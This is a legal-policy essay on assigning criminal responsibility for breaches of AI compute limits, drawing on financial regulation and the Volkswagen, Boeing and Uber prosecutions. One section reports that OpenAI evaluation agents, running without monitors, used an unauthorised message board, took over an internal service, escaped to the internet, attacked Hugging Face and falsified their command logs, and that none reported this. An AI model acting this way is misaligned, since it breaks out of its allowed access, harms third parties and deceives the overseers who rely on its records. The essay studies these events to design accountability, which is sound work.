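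The court upheld the sentences by two votes to one. Judge Gruender joined the majority only because the DeCosters had been negligent, and he agreed with the dissenting judge that imprisoning someone solely for another person's violation would raise serious due-process concerns. The opinion also cites another appeals court's earlier decision that a felony with a two-year maximum was too severe a penalty for a crime requiring no guilty mind. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. An American drafter can therefore fairly safely threaten a negligent officer with up to a year in prison. For much longer terms, the law should require proof of some awareness on the part of the accused.

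### Naming the officer in advance

Parliament created Britain's Senior Managers Regime after the financial crisis to settle who is responsible before anything goes wrong. Under the regime, in force since March 2016, financial firms tell the regulators which senior manager is responsible for what, and the regulators approve each appointment. If a firm breaks the rules, the regulators can punish the manager in charge of that area for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament originally meant to make managers prove that they had taken those steps, but the government dropped this requirement before it took effect.

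The same reforms created a crime, often called reckless mismanagement of a bank, with a maximum of seven years in prison. Under section 36 of the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013*, the prosecutor has to prove that a senior manager

- took or agreed to a decision about how to run the bank, or failed to take available steps to stop it;
- was aware at the time that carrying it out might cause the bank to fail;
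- behaved far below what anyone could reasonably expect of a person in that position; and
- thereby caused the bank to fail, because the decision brought the failure about.

Court records show no prosecutions in the crime's first eight years, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Financial Institutions* (2024), an answer to a parliamentary question. Greg Brandman, a lawyer at Eversheds, told the New Law Journal when the offence took effect that a successful prosecution was very unlikely. The last element is probably the biggest obstacle, because prosecutors have to wait for a bank to fail and then separate one manager's decision from everything else that went wrong. Few British banks have failed since 2016, so there have been few possible cases.

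The commission that recommended the crime knew that it would be difficult to prosecute, but hoped it would make managers "pause for thought". Black and Kershaw, in *Criminalising Bank managers*, shared that hope but doubted that the effect would last. They also saw a risk if prosecutions were never brought or, perhaps worse, failed. A compute-limit offence can avoid this difficulty of prosecution by punishing the breach itself, whether or not it causes harm.

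The regulators' own powers over senior managers have also produced few penalties. GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* reports only one enforcement action in the first seven years, a 2018 fine of about £642,000 on Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays. The Financial Conduct Authority, one of the two regulators, later reported that it had closed 30 investigations of senior managers since January 2022, taking no formal action in 28 and issuing a fine or public censure in two. Some of the managers in those 28 cases may have done nothing wrong.

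Firms seldom report their own leaders. According to City AM's *Number of FCA complaints about bosses ‘suspiciously’ low*, firms reported more than 15,000 incidents of misconduct in the three years to late 2024, but only 96 concerned senior leaders. That fits the earlier worry that self-reporting works better against middle managers than against the people who control the company.

The other regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), takes a more favourable view. Its *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) says the regime is "widely regarded" as having made financial firms safer. The PRA is describing its own rules, but clear responsibilities could plausibly change behaviour without many punishments. The paperwork is unpopular, and the government wants to halve the regime's burden. According to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), a bill before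 Parliament would remove the statutory requirement for written statements of responsibilities and let the regulators decide when firms need them. An AI regime would need far less paperwork, because it would have to name officers only for the few companies able to train very large models.

Simmons & Simmons also describe the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance published in July 2026. The review found that managers may struggle to show they took reasonable steps when an AI system acts by itself and people only monitor it. A compute law could prevent this by requiring a named person to approve every large run before it starts.

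Under the Online Safety Act 2023, named managers have a narrower role. When Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, demands information from an online service, it can require the company to name a senior manager who will make sure it answers. If the company then commits an offence, for example by giving false information, the manager is also guilty unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. It is also a crime for a company to ignore certain Ofcom orders to protect children, and officers are guilty too if they consented to this, connived at it or neglected their duties. Managers can be jailed for up to two years.

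Under these offences, the company usually receives a formal demand or order before anyone can be criminally liable, which makes it hard for a manager to claim ignorance. This process may be too slow to enforce a compute limit, because a training run might finish while the regulator was still drafting its order. Ofcom's early penalties under the Act were against companies. In October 2025, for instance, it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering an information request. By the end of that year, it had not announced that it was prosecuting any manager.

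Section 906 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes executives criminally liable for certifying financial reports they know to be false. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its earnings by billions of dollars, was the first chief executive to stand trial under it. Former finance chiefs testified that Scrushy had directed the fraud. He blamed subordinates, and in 2005 the jury acquitted him on every count. Weston Smith, a former HealthSouth chief financial officer who admitted certifying a false report, was sentenced to 27 months in prison.

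Scrushy's signature could not prove that he knew the reports were false. A declaration of training compute would be more useful if the signer also had to list the checks they had made. A false list would be evidence of dishonesty, and a very short one of carelessness.

### Convicting the company for failing to prevent harm

The corporate offence that Slabe proposed in August 2026 would make liability depend on the company's precautions rather than an executive's state of mind. The prosecution would have to prove only that the company developed and deployed an AI system that caused harm above a statutory threshold. Internal use would count as deployment.

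Slabe bases the proposal on a British offence of failing to prevent fraud, created in 2023. Under that offence, a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it proves it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Slabe puts the burden of proof on the company because the company holds the evidence.

Slabe rejects strict liability for the main offence, though not for lapses such as missing a reporting deadline. One reason is that American courts are wary of it. Slabe also argues that convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express, and that punishing careful and careless developers alike would discourage valuable work, since AI has so many beneficial uses.

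That last argument is weaker for a compute limit. The legislature has already decided that runs above the limit are not worth their risks, and a developer can calculate a run's total compute in advance. A defence of reasonable precautions would matter mainly when an employee broke the limit against the company's wishes. In England, the offence would make the company liable for crimes by junior engineers, which the senior-manager rule doesn't cover. In the United States, an offence with this defence could be more lenient than existing law, under which courts can convict a company for an employee's crime however good its precautions were.

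The offence Slabe proposes also would not punish executives, so it can't replace personal liability, but the two can coexist. As a policy adviser in Australia, Slabe led the introduction of workplace manslaughter laws under which negligent companies face fines in the tens of millions and their officers face up to 25 years in prison.

### A draft offence for a compute limit

The following draft combines these ideas for an invented limit of 10²⁵ FLOP.

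1. No training run may exceed 10²⁵ FLOP in total, counting restarts and the computation at every site.
2. Before a run above 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must name a senior officer with the authority to stop it and direct access to the chip records. The officer must sign the projected total and list the checks made. If the developer names nobody, the chief executive is the named officer.
3. A person commits an offence if they order, start or continue a run that breaks the limit, or fail to use their authority to stop it, and they know that it will break the limit or consciously take a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it will. An attempt is also an offence. The maximum is ten years in prison.
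4. The named officer commits a lesser offence if the run breaks the limit and they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The maximum is one year in prison.
5. An officer who was powerless to prevent the breach is not guilty of the lesser offence. Once the officer produces some evidence of this, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

Clause 3 applies to anyone, so a founder cannot escape liability by naming a subordinate. It covers attempts because US federal law has no general crime of attempt. Otherwise, if inspectors stopped an illegal run at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, prosecutors would have no completed offence to charge. The clause doesn't excuse people who misunderstood the law, which is hard on engineers if the counting rules are complicated. The regulator should therefore give binding answers to developers who ask before a run.

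The one-year maximum in clause 4 stays within what the Eighth Circuit accepted for negligent officers. The ten-year maximum for the main offence equals the American maximum for price-fixing and is half the maximum for falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation, so an executive who has already broken the limit would risk a longer sentence by covering it up.

The table applies the draft to three invented chief executives, each the named officer for a run that reached 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table also shows the results under a law that requires wilfulness and under a strict-liability law whose only defence is powerlessness. The third executive appears twice because the result depends on what that executive checked.

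| Chief executive | Law requiring wilfulness | Draft, main offence | Draft, lesser offence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered the run | Guilty if they knew it was unlawful | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Avoided asking | Hard to convict | Guilty if aware of the risk | Guilty | Guilty |
| Deceived by staff, made no checks | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Deceived by staff despite proper checks | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Uncertain |

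The first executive saw the projected total and told the team to go ahead. Like the training lead in the opening section, this executive sincerely believed that research models were exempt. Under the draft, that mistake could only reduce the sentence.

The second executive learned from the finance department that the project had booked 20% more chip time than the largest legal run would need. The executive then told staff to leave compute totals out of their reports. A jury could infer from the budget and the instruction that the executive was aware of the risk, which is enough for the main offence. Under a wilfulness standard, deliberate ignorance could count as knowledge of the total, but the prosecutor would still have to prove that the executive knew such a run was unlawful. If the jury found the executive merely inattentive, it could still convict on the lesser offence.

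Staff told the third executive that the run had used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose it used 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, for a total of 4 × 10¹⁸ per second. The reported total would have taken 26 days, but the real run took 35. An executive who compared the reported total with the chip records would have noticed nine unexplained days and could have stopped the run. An executive who never checked the records could go to prison for up to a year. Now suppose staff had also forged the chip records to show nine days of customer work, and the executive had checked them against the supplier's bill and found nothing wrong. The executive would then be innocent, and the staff would face up to ten years in prison.

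## Tracing a breach of a compute limit to the people responsible

The three invented chief executives were easy to judge because the facts about them were given. A real prosecutor would have to establish such facts from records and witnesses. In a large company, the facts may be scattered among people whose own work looked lawful.

### How a training run is decided

Developers divide the work in different ways, but a large run usually passes through the steps below. A cluster is a large group of linked chips, and a scheduler is the software that assigns jobs to them.

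| Step | Who usually does it | Records it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the budget | Chief executive and finance chief, sometimes the board | Minutes, budget requests, contracts to buy or rent chips |
| Approving the run | Head of research | A proposal giving the model's size and the amount of data, results of smaller test runs, an approval message |
| Allocating the cluster | Cluster engineer | Reservations, and a scheduler log of which job used which chips and when |
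| Writing the configuration | Run leader and engineers | A settings file, with the author and date of every change |
| Carrying out the run | Run leader and on-call staff | Training logs, saved copies of the parameters, messages about crashes and restarts |
| Counting the compute | An engineer or analyst | A script or spreadsheet, and measurements of how hard the chips worked |
| Signing the declaration | Compliance officer or a named executive | The declaration, and the emails that supplied its numbers |

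These records can show in great detail what the chips did. One line in the settings file may matter most, because it specifies whether training starts from scratch or from a saved copy of an existing model. With that line from every run, an investigator can work out which runs built the same model.

The records are much weaker evidence of what people understood. An approval message shows that the head of research agreed to a proposal, but not that they read the page with the compute total. A scheduler log identifies the account that started a job, but colleagues may share that account or a program may use it. People may also settle the awkward questions in meetings where nobody takes notes.

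### Three lawful stages and one unlawful model

Suppose the law caps the training of any model at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer has 20,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and they reach 40% of that speed. In 30 days, or 2.592 million seconds, they perform

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.592 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is less than half the cap. The developer then trains the same model for two more stages of the same length, which brings the total to about 6.2 × 10²⁵, or 24% over the cap. Each stage would be lawful on its own. The total passes the cap on the thirteenth day of the third stage, although the staff are doing the same work as the day before.

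This is a crime only if the law adds the stages together. The EU's AI Act counts "cumulative" training compute, but *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) finds it unclear whether that includes all fine-tuning, the later training that adapts an existing model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, so counting every small adjustment would create paperwork for little benefit. The paper puts the smallest increase that reliably improves a model at about 15% of its training compute, whether the developer adds it all at once or over several rounds. If an exemption for smaller increases applied to each round separately, a developer could add 14% five times and declare none of it. In the example, the second stage alone adds 100%, so no sensible exemption would cover it.

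The draft offence in the previous section has this gap because it limits each "training run". It should limit the total training a model has received, including any inherited from an earlier model.

The defence could also dispute the compute estimate. If the chips reached only 32% of their top speed, the three stages would total just under 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and nobody would have broken the law. The prosecutor would do better to calculate compute from the model's size and the amount of training data. If the model had 400 billion parameters and trained on 8.64 trillion tokens in each stage, the six-operations rule gives the same 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP per stage without an estimate of chip speed.

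### What each person knew

Suppose the developer gave the three stages different project names and filed a separate declaration for each. The next table lists what five people knew and what a prosecutor could probably prove.

| Person | What they knew | What the prosecutor could probably prove |
|---|---|---|
| Research head | Wrote a plan for one model in three stages, with a total | Knowledge of the breach |
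| Run leader | Started each new stage from the last one's saved parameters, and was told that the lawyers had approved | Knowledge that it was one model, and at least awareness of the risk |
| Chief executive | Approved three budgets of 14.4 million chip-hours, the last labelled "phase 3 of 3" | Recklessness, if a witness says they discussed the label |
| Cluster engineer | Reserved the same chips three times under three project names | Nothing criminal |
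| Compliance officer | Signed three declarations after the research head said that each covered a new model | At most, negligence in not checking the settings files |

The run leader's belief that the lawyers had approved would be a good defence to a charge that requires wilfulness, but a poor one to a charge that requires only knowledge of the facts.

The compliance officer signed a false declaration without knowing it was false. Federal law treats someone who wilfully causes another person to commit a crime as having committed it, so the research head could be guilty of making the false statement.

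The chief executive is the hardest person to tie to the breach. The three budgets add up to 43.2 million chip-hours, and the cap allows only 34.7 million if the chips run at 40% of top speed. But this excess implicates the chief executive only if he or she knew that all three budgets were for one model, and the evidence for that is the wording of one label.

### Agreement, help and deliberate ignorance

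A conspiracy charge would help prosecutors against anyone who agreed to the whole plan. The crime lies mainly in the agreement, so prosecutors could charge it after the first stage, when the developer had used less than half the cap. But they would have to show that each person joined in order to breach the cap. If the research head told nobody else the total, there was no agreement to exceed the cap.

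Aiding and abetting also requires more than knowing about a crime. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, compares two prosecutions. Staff at the classified-advertising site Backpage edited prostitution advertisements to help customers avoid detection. Two of its officers pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three more. FedEx, by contrast, carried parcels for illegal online pharmacies on the same terms as for its other customers. The Justice Department dropped that case four days into the trial, after the judge reportedly doubted that prosecutors could prove intent.

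A cluster engineer who assigns chips to every team in the same way is in FedEx's position, even if they have suspicions, but an engineer who renames jobs so that an inspector won't connect them is in a position closer to Backpage's.

Some people in the chain will have made sure that they didn't know about the breach. The U.S. Supreme Court set the test for deliberate ignorance in a civil patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had copied a French company's patented deep fryer, using one made for sale abroad that had no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, but didn't tell the lawyer about the copying, and the lawyer found no problem. The Court held by eight votes to one that Pentalpha had been wilfully blind, which counted as knowledge.

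Although the case concerned patents, the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) noted that the test could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge. Even a strong suspicion is not enough unless the person also took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The Court rejected the lower court's looser test, "deliberate indifference to a known risk".

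Like Pentalpha's lawyer, the compliance officer gave an approval that is worthless because somebody withheld the one fact that mattered. An executive who suspected the truth and arranged to keep the settings files from the compliance officer would probably meet the test. A chief executive who saw "phase 3 of 3" and asked no questions probably would not, because failing to ask isn't a deliberate step, though it could be enough under a recklessness standard.

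### When only the company knew

Under the theory of collective knowledge, a court might still find that the company knew the total even if no single person did. The leading case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), and its facts resemble the split run. Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer handed a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank filed no reports until it received a subpoena.

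The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. Prosecutors also had to prove that the bank acted wilfully, and the judge said that "flagrant organizational indifference" to the rule would be enough to prove this. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts, and the appeals court upheld the verdict. It reasoned that large companies divide up knowledge and should not escape liability by doing so.

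None of the individuals was convicted. The judge threw out the conspiracy charge, and the jury acquitted McDonough and two head tellers, even though a former teller had testified that one of the head tellers knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report because McDonough was "a good customer". Because of that testimony, the bank's conviction may not have depended on combining what different employees knew.

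If research, engineering and compliance each knew part of the split run's total compute, the collective knowledge doctrine could make the developer guilty, but it would not add to the chief executive's guilt.

Another reason the bank lost was that McDonough received the cash in a single transfer. Two years earlier, in *United States v. Anzalone*, the same court had overturned the conviction of a customer who bought nine cheques, totalling $75,000, on nine separate days. The rules did not clearly cover transactions spread over several days, and the bank hadn't known that the customer was splitting them. In 1986, Congress made it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report. A compute law could likewise make it a crime to divide a training run to avoid the cap. The research head would then be liable as soon as the second stage began.

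### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote in 1980 that when many officials contribute to a government decision in different ways, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the idea to software in 1996 and added that people who could be held to account may blame the computer instead. Responsibility is also hard to assign within companies, as it was at Volkswagen after several teams had worked on software that cheated emissions tests.

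Thompson argued that people are responsible for what they contributed unless ignorance or compulsion excuses them, and that it is no excuse that somebody else would have done the same. He rejected both blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole organisation. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees later used game theory to argue that outcomes for which nobody is responsible are rarer than philosophers had supposed. They think responsibility is more often fragmented, with different people responsible for different features of the outcome.

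The split run supports these critics because, once the facts are known, the research head looks plainly responsible and the cluster engineer plainly doesn't. The difficulty is mostly in proving those facts, which better records can make easier.

A further problem is that criminal law requires one person to have done the forbidden act with the forbidden state of mind. Five people may each deserve a little blame for not asking where a model came from, but the court can't combine their small faults into one crime. The legislature can instead make some of these faults offences in themselves, such as signing a declaration without checking the settings file.

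### The intrusions of July 2026

In the split run, people at least decided to start each stage. Nobody at OpenAI decided to break into Hugging Face. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company describes its agents as having taken dangerous actions "that no human directed". They were sitting a test of hacking ability, and many went looking outside the test environment for ways to cheat. People had nevertheless made several decisions that mattered:

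- Staff ran the tests with weaker safeguards than OpenAI uses for its public products, in order to measure what the models could do. The company's monitors, which read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, were not running on them.
- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, on-call staff traced a security alert to one of the tests and advised that it didn't need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report.
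- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal software service. They repaired it, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

Agents reached the internet again the next day and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. It also accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

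Here too, the team that saw the forbidden internet access in May and the leaders who handled the July outage knew different parts of what had happened. Someone who knew both parts and restarted the tests anyway would look reckless, but OpenAI's account does not identify such a person.

Outside investigators could not settle what OpenAI's staff knew. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They were studying the agents, and OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope. The public account of what the staff knew therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, which has an interest in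 how that account portrays it.

According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful of the agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. In a conspiracy of 1,200 people, someone would very probably have talked.

In *AI Gone Rogue*, a client briefing, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) point out that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out an intrusion. They think prosecutors could argue recklessness, because OpenAI deliberately turned off safeguards on a highly capable model, told it to exploit software weaknesses and left it some connection to the outside world. But the provision they rely on punishes a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without permission and recklessly causes damage as a result. Recklessness applies only to the damage, so prosecutors would still have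 to prove that a person intended the unauthorized access.

Cohen and colleagues also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of Morris, whose program had spread by itself through university and military computers. Morris had released it onto other people's machines on purpose, whereas OpenAI was trying to keep its agents in. British law may have a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should be an offence to recklessly or negligently release a system capable of causing such harm.

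When a machine causes harm, prosecutors may charge whoever was nearest to it. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. They found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, and Just Security reports that they did not charge its engineers either. At an AI developer, prosecutors might similarly charge the on-call engineer who let a test continue, even if someone more senior had decided to run it without monitors.

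### When AI agents launch the experiments

AI agents could also break a compute limit without being ordered to. Suppose a research head gives a group of agents a large allowance of chips and tells them to improve a model's coding. The agents start thousands of training jobs on the model, each using 10²² FLOP. After 5,000 jobs, the model has reached the cap of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even if it had no earlier training. No person approved the breach, wrote the settings file or knew the total.

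The jurist Mihailis Diamantis proposes treating an AI system's conduct as the conduct of the company that controls it and benefits from it. Slabe objects that courts would have to infer the company's state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, which may be hard to prove. Even if the proposal worked, it would allow courts to convict only the company.

Individuals would be judged on how they delegated the work to the agents. The research head chose how many chips the agents could use, whether the scheduler would stop them at the cap, and who would receive a warning. A person who let agents train a model with no automatic stop, knowing that the agents might exceed the cap, could be guilty of recklessness. Proving that the research head knew the agents would exceed it would be much harder, because the research head could truthfully say that they did not expect these jobs to do so.

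A legislature could close much of this gap by treating whoever gave an agent access to the chips as having started every job the agent starts, and by requiring that person to set a hard limit first. Forgetting to set the limit would itself be an offence. This is fairer for compute than for hacking, because software can count operations and stop a job, whereas nobody can list in advance every way an agent might break out of a test.

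### Owners, accounts and logs

The simplest remedy is to make one person accountable for a model throughout its training. Anyone who takes over the role should sign for the total compute used so far. Having a separate owner for each run would not be enough, because the split run could have three owners who each stayed within the law. As with officers designated by law, the accountable person needs the authority to stop the work, or they could be blamed for a breach they had no power to prevent.

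After the intrusions, OpenAI found that it needed something similar, and it is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A rule like this also produces evidence, because it leaves a record of who decided to continue. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record who approved any reduction in safeguards and what risks they considered. They recommend this as a defence against a charge of recklessness, but a prosecutor could use the same record to identify whom to question.

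The owner should also sign a compute account that carries the running total from one stage to the next. The account for the third stage of the split run would open at 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, add 2.1 × 10²⁵ and close at 6.2 × 10²⁵. Anyone who signed it before the stage began would know that the stage was going to break the cap. To mislead the compliance officer by calling the stage a new model, the research head would now also have to falsify the opening balance, which an inspector could check against the previous account.

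An honest account of a model's compute could still understate what the model can do, depending on the rules for what to record. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes four ways to build a highly capable model while staying below a training threshold, including reusing parts of existing models and letting the finished model compute for longer on each question. When a developer reuses parts of an older model, it is unclear how much of that model's compute should count toward the new one. Letting the finished model compute for longer requires no extra training, and none of the existing thresholds that the paper reviews applies any obligation to this method.

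To stop people from rewriting records later, developers could keep tamper-evident logs. Software gives each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the previous entry's code. If somebody changes an old entry, its code and all the later ones no longer match. A developer that sent the latest code to the regulator every day could not edit last month's records without being detected.

Such a log shows whether an entry was changed later, but not whether it was true when the software wrote it. METR found that OpenAI's agents had learned to make their records show one command while they ran another. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small-scale falsification of this kind. A log of compute use should therefore come from the chips or the scheduler, outside the control of the agents and the training team. Someone must also have time to read it. METR estimates, according to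 The Decoder, that a full investigation of an AI agent's misconduct could take weeks or months, by which time a 30-day training stage might have finished.

A developer that stayed out of the system would leave none of these records. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) simulated training spread over many sites, each too small to fall under proposed monitoring rules, and found that such training could exceed the proposed limits, though at a higher cost. Investigators would have no declarations or official logs to compare, and would depend on purchase records and the people who took part.

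## How engineers and executives have fared in earlier corporate prosecutions

Prosecutors have already had to work out who was responsible for wrongdoing within large technical companies. Volkswagen's emissions fraud is the closest precedent for an illegal training run, because it too was an engineering project that needed many people and had to be hidden from a regulator.

### Volkswagen

In about 2006, Volkswagen engineers realised that their new diesel engine could not meet American limits on nitrogen oxides. They wrote software, known as a defeat device, that recognised an official test and turned the emission controls down on the road. The cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit there. The company sold about 580,000 of these cars in the United States before it confessed in 2015. It pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. By early 2018, according to ProPublica,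 American and German prosecutors had identified more than 40 people involved.

The table lists the best-known defendants, roughly by rank, with their position in late 2026.

| Defendant | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Martin Winterkorn, group chief executive | Charged in both countries, but no verdict; German case provisionally closed |
| Rupert Stadler, head of Audi | Suspended sentence of 21 months and €1.1 million in Germany |
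| Former development chief of the VW brand | Suspended sentence of 15 months in Germany, under appeal |
| Former head of diesel engine development | 4½ years in prison in Germany, under appeal |
| Former head of drive electronics | 2 years 7 months in prison in Germany, under appeal |
| Former department head | Suspended sentence of 22 months in Germany, under appeal |
| Oliver Schmidt, manager responsible for dealings with US regulators | 7 years in prison and $400,000 in the United States |
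| James Liang, engineer | 40 months in prison and $200,000 in the United States |

Liang, a Volkswagen engineer who never supervised anyone, worked on the fraud from the start. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy* describes how he calibrated the defeat device to recognise the American tests. He later helped refine it and sat in meetings where colleagues lied to regulators.

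Schmidt, a senior manager at Volkswagen, said he suspected the cheating in 2013 but learned of it only in the summer of 2015, a few months before it ended. That August he met Californian regulators twice and tried to get the next year's cars approved without revealing the cheating software. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Senior Manager Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison* says he did this "on the instructions of management".

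Schmidt nevertheless received the maximum sentence for the two crimes he admitted, more than twice Liang's. Liang had begun cooperating as soon as the FBI knocked on his door. Schmidt had also offered to help, but investigators concluded that he lied to them for much of a five-hour interview to protect himself and his superiors.

Who was punished depended as much on where they were as on their guilt. Liang had moved to California in 2008, and officers arrested Schmidt at Miami airport during a Christmas holiday in Florida. Most of the others American prosecutors charged were in Germany, which doesn't normally extradite its citizens outside the European Union.

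### The plea of following orders

Liang asked for probation. His lawyer told the court that Liang was neither greedy nor the mastermind, and had followed orders to keep his job and support his family. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Volkswagen engineer gets prison term and $200,000 fine in emissions-cheating case* (2017), prosecutors asked for 36 months in prison and a $20,000 fine, and Judge Sean Cox imposed a longer sentence and a larger fine.

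Schmidt gave a more detailed account in a letter to Judge Cox, quoted in Gulf News' *VW bosses coached me to lie, jailed manager tells US judge*. He said that management and "high-ranking lawyers" had approved a script for his first meeting, and that "Regrettably, I agreed to follow it." The letter did not sway Cox, who told Schmidt that Schmidt had seen the cover-up as an "opportunity to shine" and climb the corporate ladder, Fortune (2017) reported. Cox said he meant the sentence to deter others.

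Both men had pleaded guilty, so the orders they had followed could only reduce their sentences. The argument would have had little chance at trial too, because the American defence of duress generally requires a threat of death or serious injury, and losing a job doesn't qualify. An order can still matter if it changes what the employee believes, as it did for the run leader who was told that the lawyers had approved. Schmidt, however, knew that he was hiding the truth.

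### The German trials

German prosecutors had fewer legal options. Germany has no corporate criminal liability, and the lawyers ProPublica interviewed said it had no relevant conspiracy offence and no general crime of lying to regulators. The main charge was therefore fraud against car buyers, which requires proof of financial loss. One law professor doubted that prosecutors could prove a loss, since the cars were safe and drove well.

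In May 2025, after almost four years and 175 days of hearings, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud over the company's diesel software and put the loss at about €2.1 billion. It held each of them guilty from the moment they knew about the software. The harshest sentence went to the former head of diesel development, whom the court placed "at the centre of events", according to *Urteil zur Dieselaffäre* (2025), a report by the news agency dpa-AFX. A former department head was also convicted, despite having been the first Volkswagen employee to admit the fraud to American authorities.

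None of these sentences is final, because all four defendants appealed. In November 2026, Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Prozess zum VW-Dieselskandal verzögert* reported that no decision was expected soon, so the two men sentenced to prison have not begun their terms. Two other trials were already under way, and two more, with ten defendants in total, were due to start that month. The last of these opened on 24 November, more than eleven years after the scandal broke, and the court has scheduled hearings until the end of 2028.

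Others have avoided trial because prosecutors dropped the case against them in return for payment, including eight of the eleven original defendants in the fourth case. One of them, a former head of Volkswagen's American business, reportedly paid €48,500, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselskandal*.

### The case against Winterkorn

American prosecutors charged Winterkorn in 2018, and German prosecutors charged him in 2019. He denies all criminal responsibility. The dispute is about what he knew and when, and much of the evidence ProPublica describes is ambiguous.

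In May 2014, a senior manager wrote a memo warning that the authorities would probably check Volkswagen's cars for a defeat device. A colleague put it in Winterkorn's weekend reading. Winterkorn accepts that he received it but does not recall whether he read it. Volkswagen's lawyers argued that the manager had predicted an investigation without saying that the cars had such a device.

The other key event was a meeting on 27 July 2015. Schmidt and an American prosecutor both said that, at the meeting, Schmidt and a colleague told Winterkorn and other executives about the cheating. One of Schmidt's slides reportedly included the word "Indictment?". Winterkorn agrees that he attended a discussion about getting the cars approved, but says he didn't know the cause of the problem until September. Volkswagen said in 2016 that it was unclear whether those present had understood that the software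 was illegal.

No court has decided who is right. Winterkorn's trial opened in September 2024 and stopped within days, after he had an accident. In July 2025, Newsday reported that the court had provisionally ended the proceedings because Winterkorn, then 78, was unfit to stand trial. The proceedings could resume if he recovers.

### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Boeing had made the program more powerful during development and let it act on a single sensor, but American prosecutors charged nobody over those decisions.

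Prosecutors charged only one person, Mark Forkner, the 737 MAX's chief technical pilot, who dealt with the Federal Aviation Administration over pilot training. He had told the agency that MCAS would operate only in rare, high-speed conditions. In November 2016 he found in a simulator that it also worked at low speeds, and messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors said he then hid the change to spare Boeing's customers the cost of extra training.

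Forkner's message looked damning, but its last word, "unknowingly", helped the defence. The colleague had replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them. Forkner's lawyers said that the engineers had not kept him informed and that he was a scapegoat. The charges also fit the case poorly. The judge dismissed two counts because MCAS was not an "aircraft part", and the other four required proof of a scheme to cheat airlines out of money. In March 2022 the jury acquitted Forkner on all four after deliberating for less than two hours.

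Boeing settled in January 2021 for $2.5 billion, most of it compensation. The agreement stated that senior management had not facilitated the deception. Prosecutors later accused Boeing of breaking the agreement but then made a new deal with the company, and a judge dismissed the charge in November 2025. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive at the time of the crashes, paid $1 million to settle a civil claim that he had misled investors, without admitting that he had done so.

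### Uber

Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer and a former federal prosecutor, testified to the Federal Trade Commission in November 2016 about an earlier data breach. Ten days later, he learned that hackers had taken the records of about 57 million users and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its programme for rewarding people who report security flaws. The hackers signed non-disclosure agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. Sullivan did not tell the Commission, or the Uber lawyers dealing with it, about the new breach.

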